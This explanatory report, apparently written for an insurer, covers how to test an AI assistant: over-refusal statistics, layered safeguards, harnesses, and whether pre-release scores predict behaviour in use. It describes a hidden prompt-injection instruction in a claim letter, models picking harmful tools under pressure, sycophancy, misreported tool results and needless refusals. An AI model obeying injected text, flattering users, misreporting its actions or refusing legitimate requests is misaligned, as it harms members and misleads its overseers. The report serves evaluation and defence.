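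Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied this on a larger scale. They took 2,000 prompts from three existing benchmarks and generated five rewordings of each. Automatic checks on meaning, wording and harmlessness left about 10,700 prompts. For each prompt that a model declined, they found the five most similar prompts that it had accepted. They scored how much the declined prompt differed from these five in the meanings of its words, the model's predicted probabilities and how unlikely each prompt was under the model. They called a refusal severely confusing if its average score passed a threshold.

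| Model | Over-refusal rate | Severely confusing share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same number of prompts (499 and 500), but about 204 of Mistral's refusals passed the threshold, compared with two of Qwen's. The over-refusal rate alone does not show this difference.

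It is less clear that the difference reflects consistency. The score rises as a declined prompt becomes less like the accepted ones, so a high score may partly reflect real differences between the prompts. The study also identified refusals by phrases such as "sorry", and tested small or old models. A simpler measure would be the share of questions that a model declines in some wordings and answers in others. The insurer can calculate this from its own results and read those questions.

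### Languages, scripts and output formats

Whether a model refuses can depend more on the required reply format than on the request. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. In one set of tests, the models had to reply with structured data containing a justification and a decision to refuse, comply or abstain. They typically declined 50% to 70% of harmless requests in this format, and sometimes over 90%. When they could reply in ordinary text, most declined almost none, though Sarvam, an Indian-language model, still declined about 17%.

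Pattnayak and Chowdhuri conclude that the required format caused most of the excess refusals. A form that offers "refuse" as an option may well encourage a model to choose it. The ordinary-text tests had only 120 harmless prompts, ten per language, which is too few to compare languages. The overall gap is still large enough to give the insurer good reason to test with the reply format its product will use.

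The script made a difference too. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri wrapped harmless tasks in adversarial instructions and counted compliance as a successful jailbreak. In the structured format, compliance averaged 75.5% for text in its native script, 41.6% for text in Latin letters and 48.8% for a mixture. Because the tasks were harmless and a malformed reply counted as an abstention, the lower compliance may reflect needless refusals and formatting errors as well as resistance to jailbreaks. Many South Asian users type their languages in Latin letters, and a product that refused their harmless requests more often would serve them worse.

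An overall rate can hide such a problem. If 10% of the insurer's harmless requests are in Spanish and the assistant declines 8% of those but 2% of the rest, its overall over-refusal rate is 2.6%. The assistant would be four times as likely to decline a harmless request in Spanish as one in another language, so the insurer should calculate the rate for each language.

A language model used as a grader may also refuse. *AfriGuard* tested language models as judges and found that up to 70% of judgements on unsafe prompts in native languages failed or were blocked. If a tester drops the failed judgements, the score may be based mainly on the milder prompts.

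### Anthropic's case against relying on refusal rates

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. Refusing is only one way to reduce harm, and sometimes it increases it. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as saying that simply declining to engage with a user in crisis is a failure.

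For example, a member who asks the insurer whether life insurance pays out after a suicide may be a bereaved relative, or may be thinking of suicide. A flat refusal would pass some tests and a bare quotation of the policy would pass others, but neither would direct a person in danger to help. Anthropic recommends that subject specialists, such as psychologists, help define an appropriate response before testing begins.

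Anthropic also argues that a single-prompt test can miss harm that develops over a conversation. In its example, reported by the Indian newspaper Business Standard, a user presents a romance scam as an effort to find a financially secure partner for a widowed relative, and each question may look harmless by itself. Anthropic has another model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. Cisco's jailbreak tests also support testing longer conversations, since the 15 models it tested ranked differently over several turns than over one.

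If one inappropriate reply fails the whole conversation, longer conversations are more likely to fail. If each reply has an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, a five-reply conversation has a 9.6% chance of failing, and a 20-reply conversation has a 33% chance. Conversation-level scores are therefore comparable only if the conversations are about equally long. Over-refusals accumulate in the same way. If the over-refusal rate is 2% per question, a user who asks five harmless questions has a 9.6% chance of being refused at least once.

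Anthropic recommends measuring needless refusals as well as harmful compliance. The insurer could pair the scam conversation with one in which a recently widowed member asks about changing a policy's beneficiary.

Anthropic bases these recommendations on its own experience as a developer, and they don't show how often a high refusal rate conceals poor behaviour. Experimental evidence does support testing beyond plain text. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models more often failed to refuse when they used tools, regardless of the prompt's length or format.

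### When the provider moves the boundary

A measured refusal rate can become outdated even if the model's name stays the same. This could have happened when OpenAI adjusted GPT-6.2's refusal boundaries after the decline in jailbreak resistance. thezvi describes the decline as partly mitigated, but the system card statement it quotes gives no details of how OpenAI made the adjustment or how the change affected harmless requests. If the models now refuse more requests, some of the improvement in safety may have come from refusing legitimate questions, so a buyer should also ask how the over-refusal rate changed.

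The boundary can also differ between customers. According to the card, OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small, separately approved group. A refusal rate measured under that group's access would not apply to the insurer, and an over-refusal rate measured under ordinary access would overstate how often the model over-refuses the approved group.

The insurer can check for such changes with a fixed set of harmless questions close to the boundary, such as ones about drug doses, overdoses and disputed claims. It should send them from its own account, with its own system prompt, whenever the provider announces an update. Suppose that, out of 500 questions, the updated model declines 12 that the old version answered and answers two that the old version declined. The over-refusal rate has risen by two percentage points, with a margin of error of about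 1.5 points, so the boundary has probably moved.

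## From the model's scores to the assembled system

The insurer has accuracy, robustness, jailbreak and refusal scores for its preferred model. Once it adds a system prompt, retrieval, tools, memory and safeguards, some of these scores will no longer apply. The finished assistant may be safer or less safe than the model alone.

### What each part changes

Parts of the system that act before the model, such as the system prompt or the search step, change the model's input, so a score measured without them may no longer describe how the model responds. An output filter acts after the model, so the score still describes the model, but users no longer see every response the model writes.

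The table gives the direction in which each part usually moves the four scores, though a particular product could be an exception.

| Part | Accuracy | Robustness | Jailbreak resistance | Refusal and over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Up or down | Up or down | Up or down | Both up if it narrows the permitted topics |
| Retrieval | Up with the right passage, down with a wrong one | Down if rewording changes which passage it finds | Down if documents contain hostile instructions | Up or down |
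| Tools | Up for lookups and sums, down when they fail | Down if small errors add up over several steps | Down if results contain hostile instructions | Refusal often down |
| Memory | Up or down | Down if old messages change the answer | Down if an attack can continue across sessions | Up or down |
| Safeguards | Down if they block correct answers | Down if they react to wording | Up | Both up |

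The system prompt changes which requests the assistant should decline, and it can also expose confidential information. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, advise developers to assume that users may be able to extract it. If the prompt states the amount above which staff review a claim, a member who extracts it knows how to avoid review by claiming less.

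Retrieval can leak private information even if the model is well behaved. Suppose a member asks her insurer's system what her last claim paid, and the search step returns another member's letter. Her request is harmless, so refusal scores don't measure this risk. The insurer has to test who can retrieve which documents.

Tools can change both a model's accuracy and its rank. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) reports on a benchmark of 676 tasks in Mac applications. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of them on the first attempt in OpenClaw, a harness with a command line and ready-made recipes for common tasks. With only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, it solved 39.2% and fell behind GPT-5.4, which solved 58.4%.

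Most of the gain came from the recipes. Claude in OpenClaw solved 89.4% of the tasks that matched a recipe, compared with 55.9% for a plain screenshot agent. On tasks without a recipe, most models did worse in OpenClaw than outside it. The insurer should therefore test unusual claims separately from the common ones its developers have written instructions for.

Memory can help the assistant recall that a member has already met her deductible, or mislead it with last year's figure. A test that starts every conversation with an empty memory would show neither effect, so the insurer should include test accounts with a history.

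The software that connects these parts can have its own weaknesses. *SafeClawBench* runs 436 adversarial tasks in a replica of a real agent platform and checks whether each component follows its security rules. The paper argues that most benchmarks underestimate the risks because they look only at the model's responses and tool calls.

### When retrieval, the model and a tool must all succeed

Suppose a member wants to file a claim. The search step finds the right policy page 95% of the time, the model reads the page correctly 90% of the time, and the claims form works 97% of the time. If the failures are independent and all three steps must succeed, the assistant files the claim correctly this often:

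0.95 × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.829, or about 83%

No single part fails more than 10% of the time, but the assistant fails on about 17% of claims. A better model would help, but even a perfect one would leave the success rate at 0.95 × 0.97, or about 92%. An insurer that needs 95% must therefore also improve the search step or the form.

If the failures are not independent, the result could be anywhere from 82% to 90%. It is 82% if the three kinds of failure never coincide, because they then add up to 5 + 10 + 3 = 18%. It is 90% if every search or form failure falls on a claim the model would have got wrong anyway. The overlap matters little here, since independence already gives a figure near the bottom of the range.

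A bigger risk is that the model's 90% accuracy won't hold in the assembled system. The insurer measured it with the right page in the input, but the search step may return that page along with nine irrelevant ones. If these distract the model and its accuracy falls to 80%, the product of the rates is 74%.

The assistant can also do better than the product of its components' success rates. If the form's failures are brief and independent, one automatic retry raises the form's success rate from 97% to 99.9% and the assistant's to about 85%. For simple questions, the model may answer correctly even when the search fails. Multiplying the rates is useful for planning, but the insurer still has to measure the assembled assistant.

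### A model and a filter can miss the same requests

With layered safeguards, a harmful answer reaches the member only if every layer fails. Suppose the model wrongly answers 5% of harmful requests and a filter misses 10% of them. If the two fail independently, both fail on 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of harmful requests.

That figure depends almost entirely on independence. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the model fails on 50 and the filter on 100:

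| How the failures overlap | Requests that get past both | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The filter catches every request the model misses | 0 | 0% |
| The failures are independent | 5 | 0.5% |
| The filter misses every request the model misses | 50 | 5% |

In the last case the filter adds no protection on these requests, even though it catches 90% of them by itself. Failures could well overlap in practice. For example, an attacker who disguises a request by misspelling its key words may fool both the model and the filter, especially if their developers trained them on similar examples.

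The insurer can't tell from the two separate rates where in this range the assistant falls, but it can find out by running both layers on the same requests. It could also send the filter only the 50 requests that the model failed. If the filter misses 20 of those, the joint failure rate is 2%, four times the figure for independent failures. Before either test, the insurer should check whether the model's published refusal rate already includes the provider's own blocks, or it may count one filter twice.

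Each added layer can increase needless refusals. If the model declines 2% of harmless requests and the filter blocks 1%, the system refuses between 2% and 3% of members' harmless requests, depending on how many both would refuse. At the insurer's volume, the filter could add almost 10,000 needless refusals a day.

### One instruction, three models

Vishwarupe and colleagues go further than recommending joint tests. They argue that model-level evidence alone can't support conclusions about a deployed system's alignment (roughly, how well it does what its users and developers intend). Besides the formula B = f(M, S, C), they offer an audit of benchmarks and an experiment.

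For the audit, two trained coders examined 16 benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, Chatbot Arena and SafetyBench. They rated how far each one measures eight aspects of working with a user, such as handling unclear requests and remembering earlier turns. None measured whether a response helps the user check it. Only τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, got even partial credit for measuring whether users can steer how the model works.

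The coders agreed on 120 of 128 ratings, and nearly all the disagreements ended with the lower rating. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this policy conservative, but choosing the lower rating makes it easier to conclude that a benchmark leaves something out. It hardly matters here, because the coders disagreed on only one benchmark's rating for help with checking. The audit is good evidence that these benchmarks leave out an important quality, but it included no new tests of models, so it can't show whether the existing scores predict that quality anyway.

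The 180-transcript experiment gave three models 15 requests about medicine, law and technology under four system prompts. Three of the 15 requests were complete, and the other 12 left out something the model needed to know. Coders who didn't know which prompt the model had received rated each response from 0 to 2. These are the average ratings for helping the user check the answer, with 12 responses behind each figure:

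| Instruction in the system prompt | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Clarify the request first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Help the user check the answer | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The last instruction helped only Claude. Llama did best with no instruction, though the differences between its scores could be due to chance.

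Claude's result supports the claim, because a test without the instruction would have badly underestimated a product that included it. GPT-4o's result is evidence against it, because the model's rating with no instruction accurately predicted its rating under all the other prompts. A plain prompt would have been enough to test that quality in GPT-4o, but nobody could have known this without testing the others.

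The experiment is also narrower than the claim. It varied only the system prompt and included no retrieval, tools, memory, filters or real users. It didn't measure accuracy, jailbreak resistance or refusals. The coders rewarded much the same things the last prompt asked for, such as stated assumptions and ways to verify the answer, so the test partly measured how well each model follows instructions. Instruction-following is a model-level quality, and a good score for it might have predicted Claude's response.

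Vishwarupe and colleagues also say that evidence from one level gives only an upper bound for the levels above it. If they mean scores, their own results contradict this, since the instruction raised Claude's rating from 0.42 to 2.00. A system can score higher or lower than the model it uses.

Their argument shows that model-level evidence isn't always sufficient, but not that it is uninformative. A much larger experiment suggests that the choice of model can matter a great deal.

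### Model and harness on everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in five harnesses on 100 personal-assistant tasks. Developers built the tasks around common subjects found by grouping more than 10 million real user queries. A typical request is 43 words long, but the model has to work through a median of 188 files, which may include outdated records and phishing emails. In each harness, each model attempted each task three times at each of three effort levels. One model did not run in one harness, which left 53,100 runs.

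Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded 90 of the tasks against a list of criteria for correctness and safety. A run passed only if it met every criterion. In one task, the assistant had to choose a restaurant and name the files that supported its choice. It chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs, but only 152 runs passed, mostly because the others left out the file names. A ShellBench pass rate can therefore be lower than the share of runs that got the main answer right.

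Even the best models passed only about six runs in ten, and they were much less consistent than that suggests:

| | One attempt | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| Average of all 59 combinations | 44.4% | 61.2% | 28.2% |

A user who gave GPT-6 Astra the same task three times would get three good results less than half the time. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) acknowledges that some of this inconsistency may come from the grader. In a separate check, the automated grader marked 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly and gave six of them both a pass and a fail.

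Koc and colleagues took the average pass rate of every combination of model and harness and calculated how much of the variation each choice explained. Among the 11 models that ran in all five harnesses, the choice of model explained 95.7% and the choice of harness 0.36%. The remaining 4% came from particular pairings and from chance.

These shares depend on which models are in the comparison. ShellBench included some weak ones, so average pass rates ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%. Among the five best models, the choice of model explained 65.6% of the variation and the choice of harness 16.5%. A buyer with a shortlist is in a different position again, because the top three models are almost equal on average:

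| Harness | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 62.4% | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| Pi | 65.3% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| Hermes | 64.7% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| Codex | 64.7% | 60.0% | 63.6% |
| Claude Code | 55.4% | 63.0% | 53.2% |
| Average | 62.5% | 61.9% | 61.4% |

These models' averages differ by only 1.1 points, but changing the harness moves each model's score by 5 to 12 points. Astra leads Fable by 4.3 points in Pi and trails it by 7.6 in Claude Code. So the model's score is a good way to rule out weak candidates, but the insurer should test the last two or three in its own harness.

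The harness has had larger effects on other benchmarks. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, a set of 350 coding tasks, changing the model moved the score by 29.4 points and changing the harness moved it by 27.4. One model in OpenClaw solved 19.1% of the tasks with a minimal adapter (the code that connects the harness to the benchmark) and 73.4% with the full adapter. ShellBench compared five established harnesses, each with its default tools, so its results are weak evidence about a harness that the insurer's own developers have just written. As on ARC-AGI-3, a poor fit between model and harness can prevent the model from doing most of what it is capable of.

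The OpenClaw Foundation, where Koc is chief architect, makes one of the five harnesses, so it has an interest in the comparison. But OpenClaw's published average was only a hundredth of a point higher than Pi's, and OpenClaw fell to fourth place when the researchers removed the criteria about naming sources and avoiding outdated information.

### Correct work that fails on safety

ShellBench's safety criteria cover actions that the assistant should avoid during an ordinary task. In one task, the assistant can use a private calendar entry to choose a clinic appointment but must not reveal the entry in its reply. An accuracy score would count all 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion as successes, but 2,589 of them (9.9%) failed a safety criterion.

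Overall, 15.7% of runs failed at least one safety criterion. GPT-6 Astra failed in 9.4% of its runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 24.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the fourth-highest pass rate but failed on safety in 20.6% of runs, more than twice as often as Astra. Here too, the model explained more of the variation than the harness did (75.5% compared with 4.7%).

Some of these failures are omissions rather than dangerous acts. Among the tasks chosen for public release, the criterion failed most often required a plan for collecting a child from school, and an answer could fail it just by not mentioning the child. Runs that produced no files failed every criterion of their task, and excluding them lowers Gemini's rate to 15.8%. The grader may also have been too harsh. When people checked a sample of its safety marks, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 fails.

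### Hostile documents and unrequested actions

Refusal and jailbreak tests are usually designed for cases where any harmful intent comes from the user and the harm is in the reply. When an assistant reads documents and uses tools, the harmful intent can come from whoever wrote a document, and the harm can be in what the assistant does with a tool.

In a prompt injection, the model treats an attacker's text as instructions. Natanzi and Tang distinguish this from a jailbreak, which gets a model to violate its safety policy, though one attack can be both. An injection is indirect if the attacker hides the instructions in outside content, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. Suppose a member uploads a letter from a clinic and asks the assistant to file a claim, but someone has added an instruction in white text to send the payment to a different bank account. The member has done nothing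 wrong, and the assistant should not refuse her request.

The model's scores are weak evidence about this case. Its refusal rate was measured on openly harmful requests, while changing a bank account is a routine task that the assistant may perform many times a day. The change is harmful only because the instruction came from the letter rather than the member. A model could resist every jailbreak in a test and still follow the instruction in the letter.

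The insurer could plant instructions in 200 otherwise ordinary letters and count how often the assistant carries them out. It should also count how many of the 200 claims the assistant files correctly, because an assistant that rejected every letter would pass the first test without filing any claims. Natanzi and Tang list defences outside the model, including minimal permissions and human approval. If the assistant has no tool for changing bank details, a successful injection can't change them, whatever the model's scores.

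The reply may also not show the harm. A chatbot without tools can do harm only through what it writes, but an assistant with tools can delete a record and then write a polite, accurate message about another topic. It can also tell a member that it has filed her claim when it hasn't. A grader that reads only the reply would miss both failures, so the insurer has to inspect the tool calls and the claims database.

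A model can take harmful actions even when no one is attacking it. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes a benchmark in which an agent can choose between a safe tool that keeps failing and a harmful one that works. On average, models chose the harmful tool 18.6% of the time without pressure and 46.9% under pressure. OpenAI's o3 rose from 2.2% to 10.5% under the greatest pressure. When the testers also gave the harmful tool an innocent name, the rate reached 40.3%, although the models still had information about its consequences.

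The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and the scenarios leave no safe way to finish the task, so these rates don't estimate how often an agent would misbehave in normal use. They show that an agent's good behaviour when everything works is weak evidence of how it will behave when a tool fails. The UK AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra sometimes carried out unrequested attacks in simulation. The insurer could make its claims form fail repeatedly and see whether the assistant tells the member, keeps trying, or uses a staff override that it shouldn't use.

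### Testing the finished assistant

In July 2026, Singapore AISI published a procedure for testing whole systems, adapted from IMDA's guide. The tester first lists what the system can do, how each function could fail, which safeguards are in place, and what would happen if those safeguards failed too. For the insurer, the list might include inventing cover that a policy doesn't provide, showing one member another's records, filing the wrong claim, and obeying instructions in an uploaded letter. The likelihood and impact of each failure determine how much testing it needs.

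The next step is to build a realistic test environment. The tester should reach the assistant the same way members do, with the same filters, memory and tools. The environment must also be isolated so that a test claim doesn't trigger a real payment. The insurer could use a copy of its claims database with invented members. The copied claims form should produce the same errors and delays as the real one, because a form that always worked would hide mistakes the assistant makes when the form fails.

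Singapore AISI asks for test cases that represent the system's purpose, cover all the relevant topics and failures, and reflect the ways people use it. The insurer can reuse its 500 questions without pasting in the right policy page. Comparing the results question by question with the earlier model test will show how many correct answers were lost and gained by assembling the assistant. The test also needs claims to file, letters to read, and conversations with confused and hostile members. A small first batch can expose basic faults before the insurer pays for a full test.

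The measures should cover both the result and how the assistant reached it:

| Test case | Result to check | Steps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage question | The answer matches the policy | The search step found the current page |
| Claim filing | The database contains the right claim | The assistant opened only this member's records |
| Letter with hidden instructions | The claim is right and nothing else has changed | The assistant did not attempt the hidden instruction |
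| Claims form out of order | The member knows that her claim is not filed | The assistant did not use a staff override |

How strictly to check the steps depends on the task. If the insurer's rules require an identity check before every claim, the order of the steps matters. For an open question, the assistant may reach the right answer by a route the tester didn't expect, so Singapore AISI recommends checking milestones or the final state rather than each step. It also suggests measuring response time and cost, since an accurate assistant may be too slow or expensive to use.

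After the test, the insurer should break the results down by type of request and read the logs of the failures. If the earlier multiplication of the parts' separate scores predicts that the assistant will file 83% of claims correctly, but it files only 70% correctly, at least one part is behaving differently in the assembled product. The insurer can then test the parts one at a time to find out which.

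There is no universal pass mark, so Singapore AISI suggests two kinds of threshold. Some failures, such as showing a member someone else's medical records, are unacceptable however well the assistant does overall, and the insurer must fix the assistant and retest it until they stop. If a retest finds no failures in 300 cases, the true failure rate could still be almost 1%. For other failures, the insurer can compare the assistant with its previous version or with its call-centre staff. If the staff answer 88% of the same questions correctly, an assistant that answers 85% correctly is slightly worse than the service that members already have.

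The insurer should keep these test cases and rerun them all whenever any part changes. A new search index, for example, can affect which passages the model receives. Singapore AISI also recommends monitoring after launch, because both the services connected to a system and the ways people use it can change. It offers no data on how well its procedure predicts failures in use.

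## Comparing test scores with behaviour in use

The insurer tests the finished assistant before members depend on it, so even a thorough test cannot show whether versions that do well in testing go on to serve members well. This is a question of predictive validity, and the insurer can answer it only with records from versions already in use.

### Testing whether a score predicts an outcome

The insurer should choose the outcome before it looks at the records, or it may pick whichever one happens to agree with its test. Suppose it chooses the resolved-request rate, the share of requests after which the member doesn't contact the insurer again about the same matter within seven days. (This counts members who give up as satisfied, so the insurer should also phone a sample of them.) It then lists each earlier version's test score beside its rate in use:

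| Version | Test score | Resolved requests | Gap in points | Rank in test | Rank in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 61% | 19 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 84% | 66% | 18 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 88% | 65% | 23 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 90% | 70% | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 93% | 69% | 24 | 1 | 2 |

Taken at face value, the test scores are about 20 points too high. They are much better at predicting the ranking. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). If D is the sum of the squared differences in rank and n is the number of versions:

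rank correlation = 1 − 6 × D ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Four versions differ by one rank each, so D is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8. With only five versions, though, a test that ranked them at random would do this well about 7% of the time, because eight of the 120 possible orders give a correlation of 0.8 or higher.

The insurer can partly correct for a gap this steady. In a straight line fitted to the five versions, the share of requests resolved rises by about 0.6 percentage points for each point of test score. The line predicts that a new version scoring 95% will resolve 71% of requests, but the 95% prediction interval runs from 63% to 79%. Assuming that the new version will match the last one gives 69%, without using the test score. The test helps to predict the share of requests resolved only if its forecasts are more accurate than that assumption over several launches.

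The versions' results may also differ for reasons unrelated to the model. If version 3 ran in January, when deductibles reset and members are confused about their cover, its low rate may reflect the season. Assigning members at random to the old or new version during the same weeks would remove this problem. The records exclude versions that the insurer rejected because of their scores, so the insurer can't use them to tell how a version that scored 60% would have performed.

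### The Oxford trial of medical advice

A randomised trial led by the University of Oxford compared the performance of language models alone with that of members of the public using them. According to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, the researchers and a group of doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They gave these directly to three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R). They then recruited 1,298 people in Britain, who worked through scenarios with either a model or their usual sources, such as a web search.

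| | Models alone | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Without that comparison, 44.2% might look like a useful improvement over not using a model.

The models alone outscored the people using them by about 60 points at identifying the condition, but by only 12 at choosing what to do. No single adjustment would convert the models' scores into the users' scores. The models alone did better at identifying conditions than at choosing an action, while the people using them did better at choosing an action than at identifying conditions.

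Part of the gap came from users leaving out relevant details. In an example from CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a participant mentioned severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour but not where or how often they occurred. The model suggested indigestion, although the scenario described gallstones. About half of the mistakes appeared to come from such omissions, though that share is probably rough because the researchers studied only around 30 conversations in detail.

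The models contributed too. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that their answers changed with slight variations in the question, and that they often mixed good and bad advice, which users struggled to separate. One participant with symptoms of bleeding on the brain wrote of the "worst headache ever" and was told to go to hospital, while another called the headache "terrible" and was told to lie down in a dark room.

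The percentages may differ today. OpenAI told the New York Times, whose report CNA carries, that it had phased out the model used in the trial and that its current models are roughly six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. OpenAI's figure doesn't show that users now make better decisions. Ethan Goh, a researcher at Stanford, also pointed out that the participants asked about invented illnesses, and people may describe their own symptoms differently.

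The trial is therefore weak evidence about how well people would do with a current model, but much stronger evidence that testing a model on complete cases can't replace testing it with people. The insurer's 500 questions have the same limitation if claims handlers wrote them with all the relevant facts included. The insurer could recruit 200 people, give each a scenario with a known answer, and assign half to the assistant and half to the existing help pages. With groups that small, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 percentage points, so the insurer could detect only whether the assistant did much better or much worse than the help pages.

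### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw an April 2025 update to GPT-4o even though people had helped test it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion, and it released the model because users had reacted well.

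OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. One of them rewarded the model during training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

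None of the automated tests measured sycophancy, so they may have been accurate about everything they did measure. The A/B test is more troubling for a buyer because it used real people and its result was still misleading. Users' approval was a poor measure for detecting a tendency to seek approval. The insurer could make the same mistake by relying on members' ratings. A member who is wrongly told that her operation is covered will probably click the thumbs-up, and will discover the error only when the bill arrives. Counting how often claims handlers later reverse the assistant's answers would catch such errors.

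OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests and block launches over qualitative doubts even when the metrics look good. A single failure can't show how often good test results precede a bad launch. Finding that out requires recording forecasts for many behaviours over several releases.

### Forecasts from real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared test results with behaviour in use for the GPT-5 series. They took random ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share it flagged to forecast the rate after release. Once the new model was released, they applied the same grader to real conversations with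 it. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models from August 2025 to March 2026.

They compared these forecasts with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test made of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The test covers nine of the 20 categories. In 13 cases, the rate of misbehaviour in use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases and the challenging prompts in seven, about the number expected by chance. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test couldn't show any change. When smaller changes are included, the replayed conversations were right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

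Predicting the level was harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents tool results | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Helps with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Helps with non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Presents as true what its reasoning treats as untrue | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
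| Uses the browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The forecast in the first row would have been valuable to the insurer, whose assistant must not tell members that it has filed a claim when it hasn't. The rate more than tripled, and the forecast was almost exactly right. In the last row, the actual rate was 21 times the forecast, which wrongly predicted an improvement.

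Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. They were closer to the actual behaviour in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score on the researchers' main measure was slightly worse. They were closer in eight of the 11 categories where behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where it changed less. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much, so a buyer can't use the forecasts for those categories alone.

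Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the replay software and the live product. When Williams and colleagues removed that source of error from their comparison, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed the main difference, but they haven't yet reported new forecasts showing whether accuracy improved.

Only the first of two sets of GPT-5.4 forecasts was registered before the model's release, on 6 March 2026. The researchers then improved the software and registered the second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The first set beat estimates based on the challenging prompts, but by a margin that chance could explain. The second set had a clearer lead, which shrank when the researchers corrected an error that had put the challenging prompts at a disadvantage.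 The results for the earlier models are all retrospective.

The comparison is also limited because the same grader produced both the forecast and the outcome. If the grader misses some type of harmful reply, it will miss it both before and after the release, and the two rates will agree even though both are wrong. The outcome also counts only bad replies and doesn't measure how many people they harmed.

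### Replaying the insurer's own conversations

The published accuracy may not apply to the insurer's assistant. The ChatGPT sample excluded business customers, software that calls the model through OpenAI's programming interface, and conversations with attached files. The assistant uses that interface, and the insurer's members will upload letters.

But the insurer can use the method itself by taking 10,000 random conversations with its current assistant, having the candidate model write the next reply in each, and grading the replies. It should also replay the conversations with the current model. If the rate of wrong answers in that replay differs from the rate members experienced, the replay doesn't reproduce the product faithfully.

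Claim filings are harder to replay because the model must not file real claims. Williams and colleagues studied a similar problem with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using another model to simulate the tools' responses. A judge saw a real and a simulated session and had to pick the real one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would be wrong 50% of the time. It wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time once the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The insurer has an easier task because it can reuse the isolated copy of its claims system from the test of the finished assistant.

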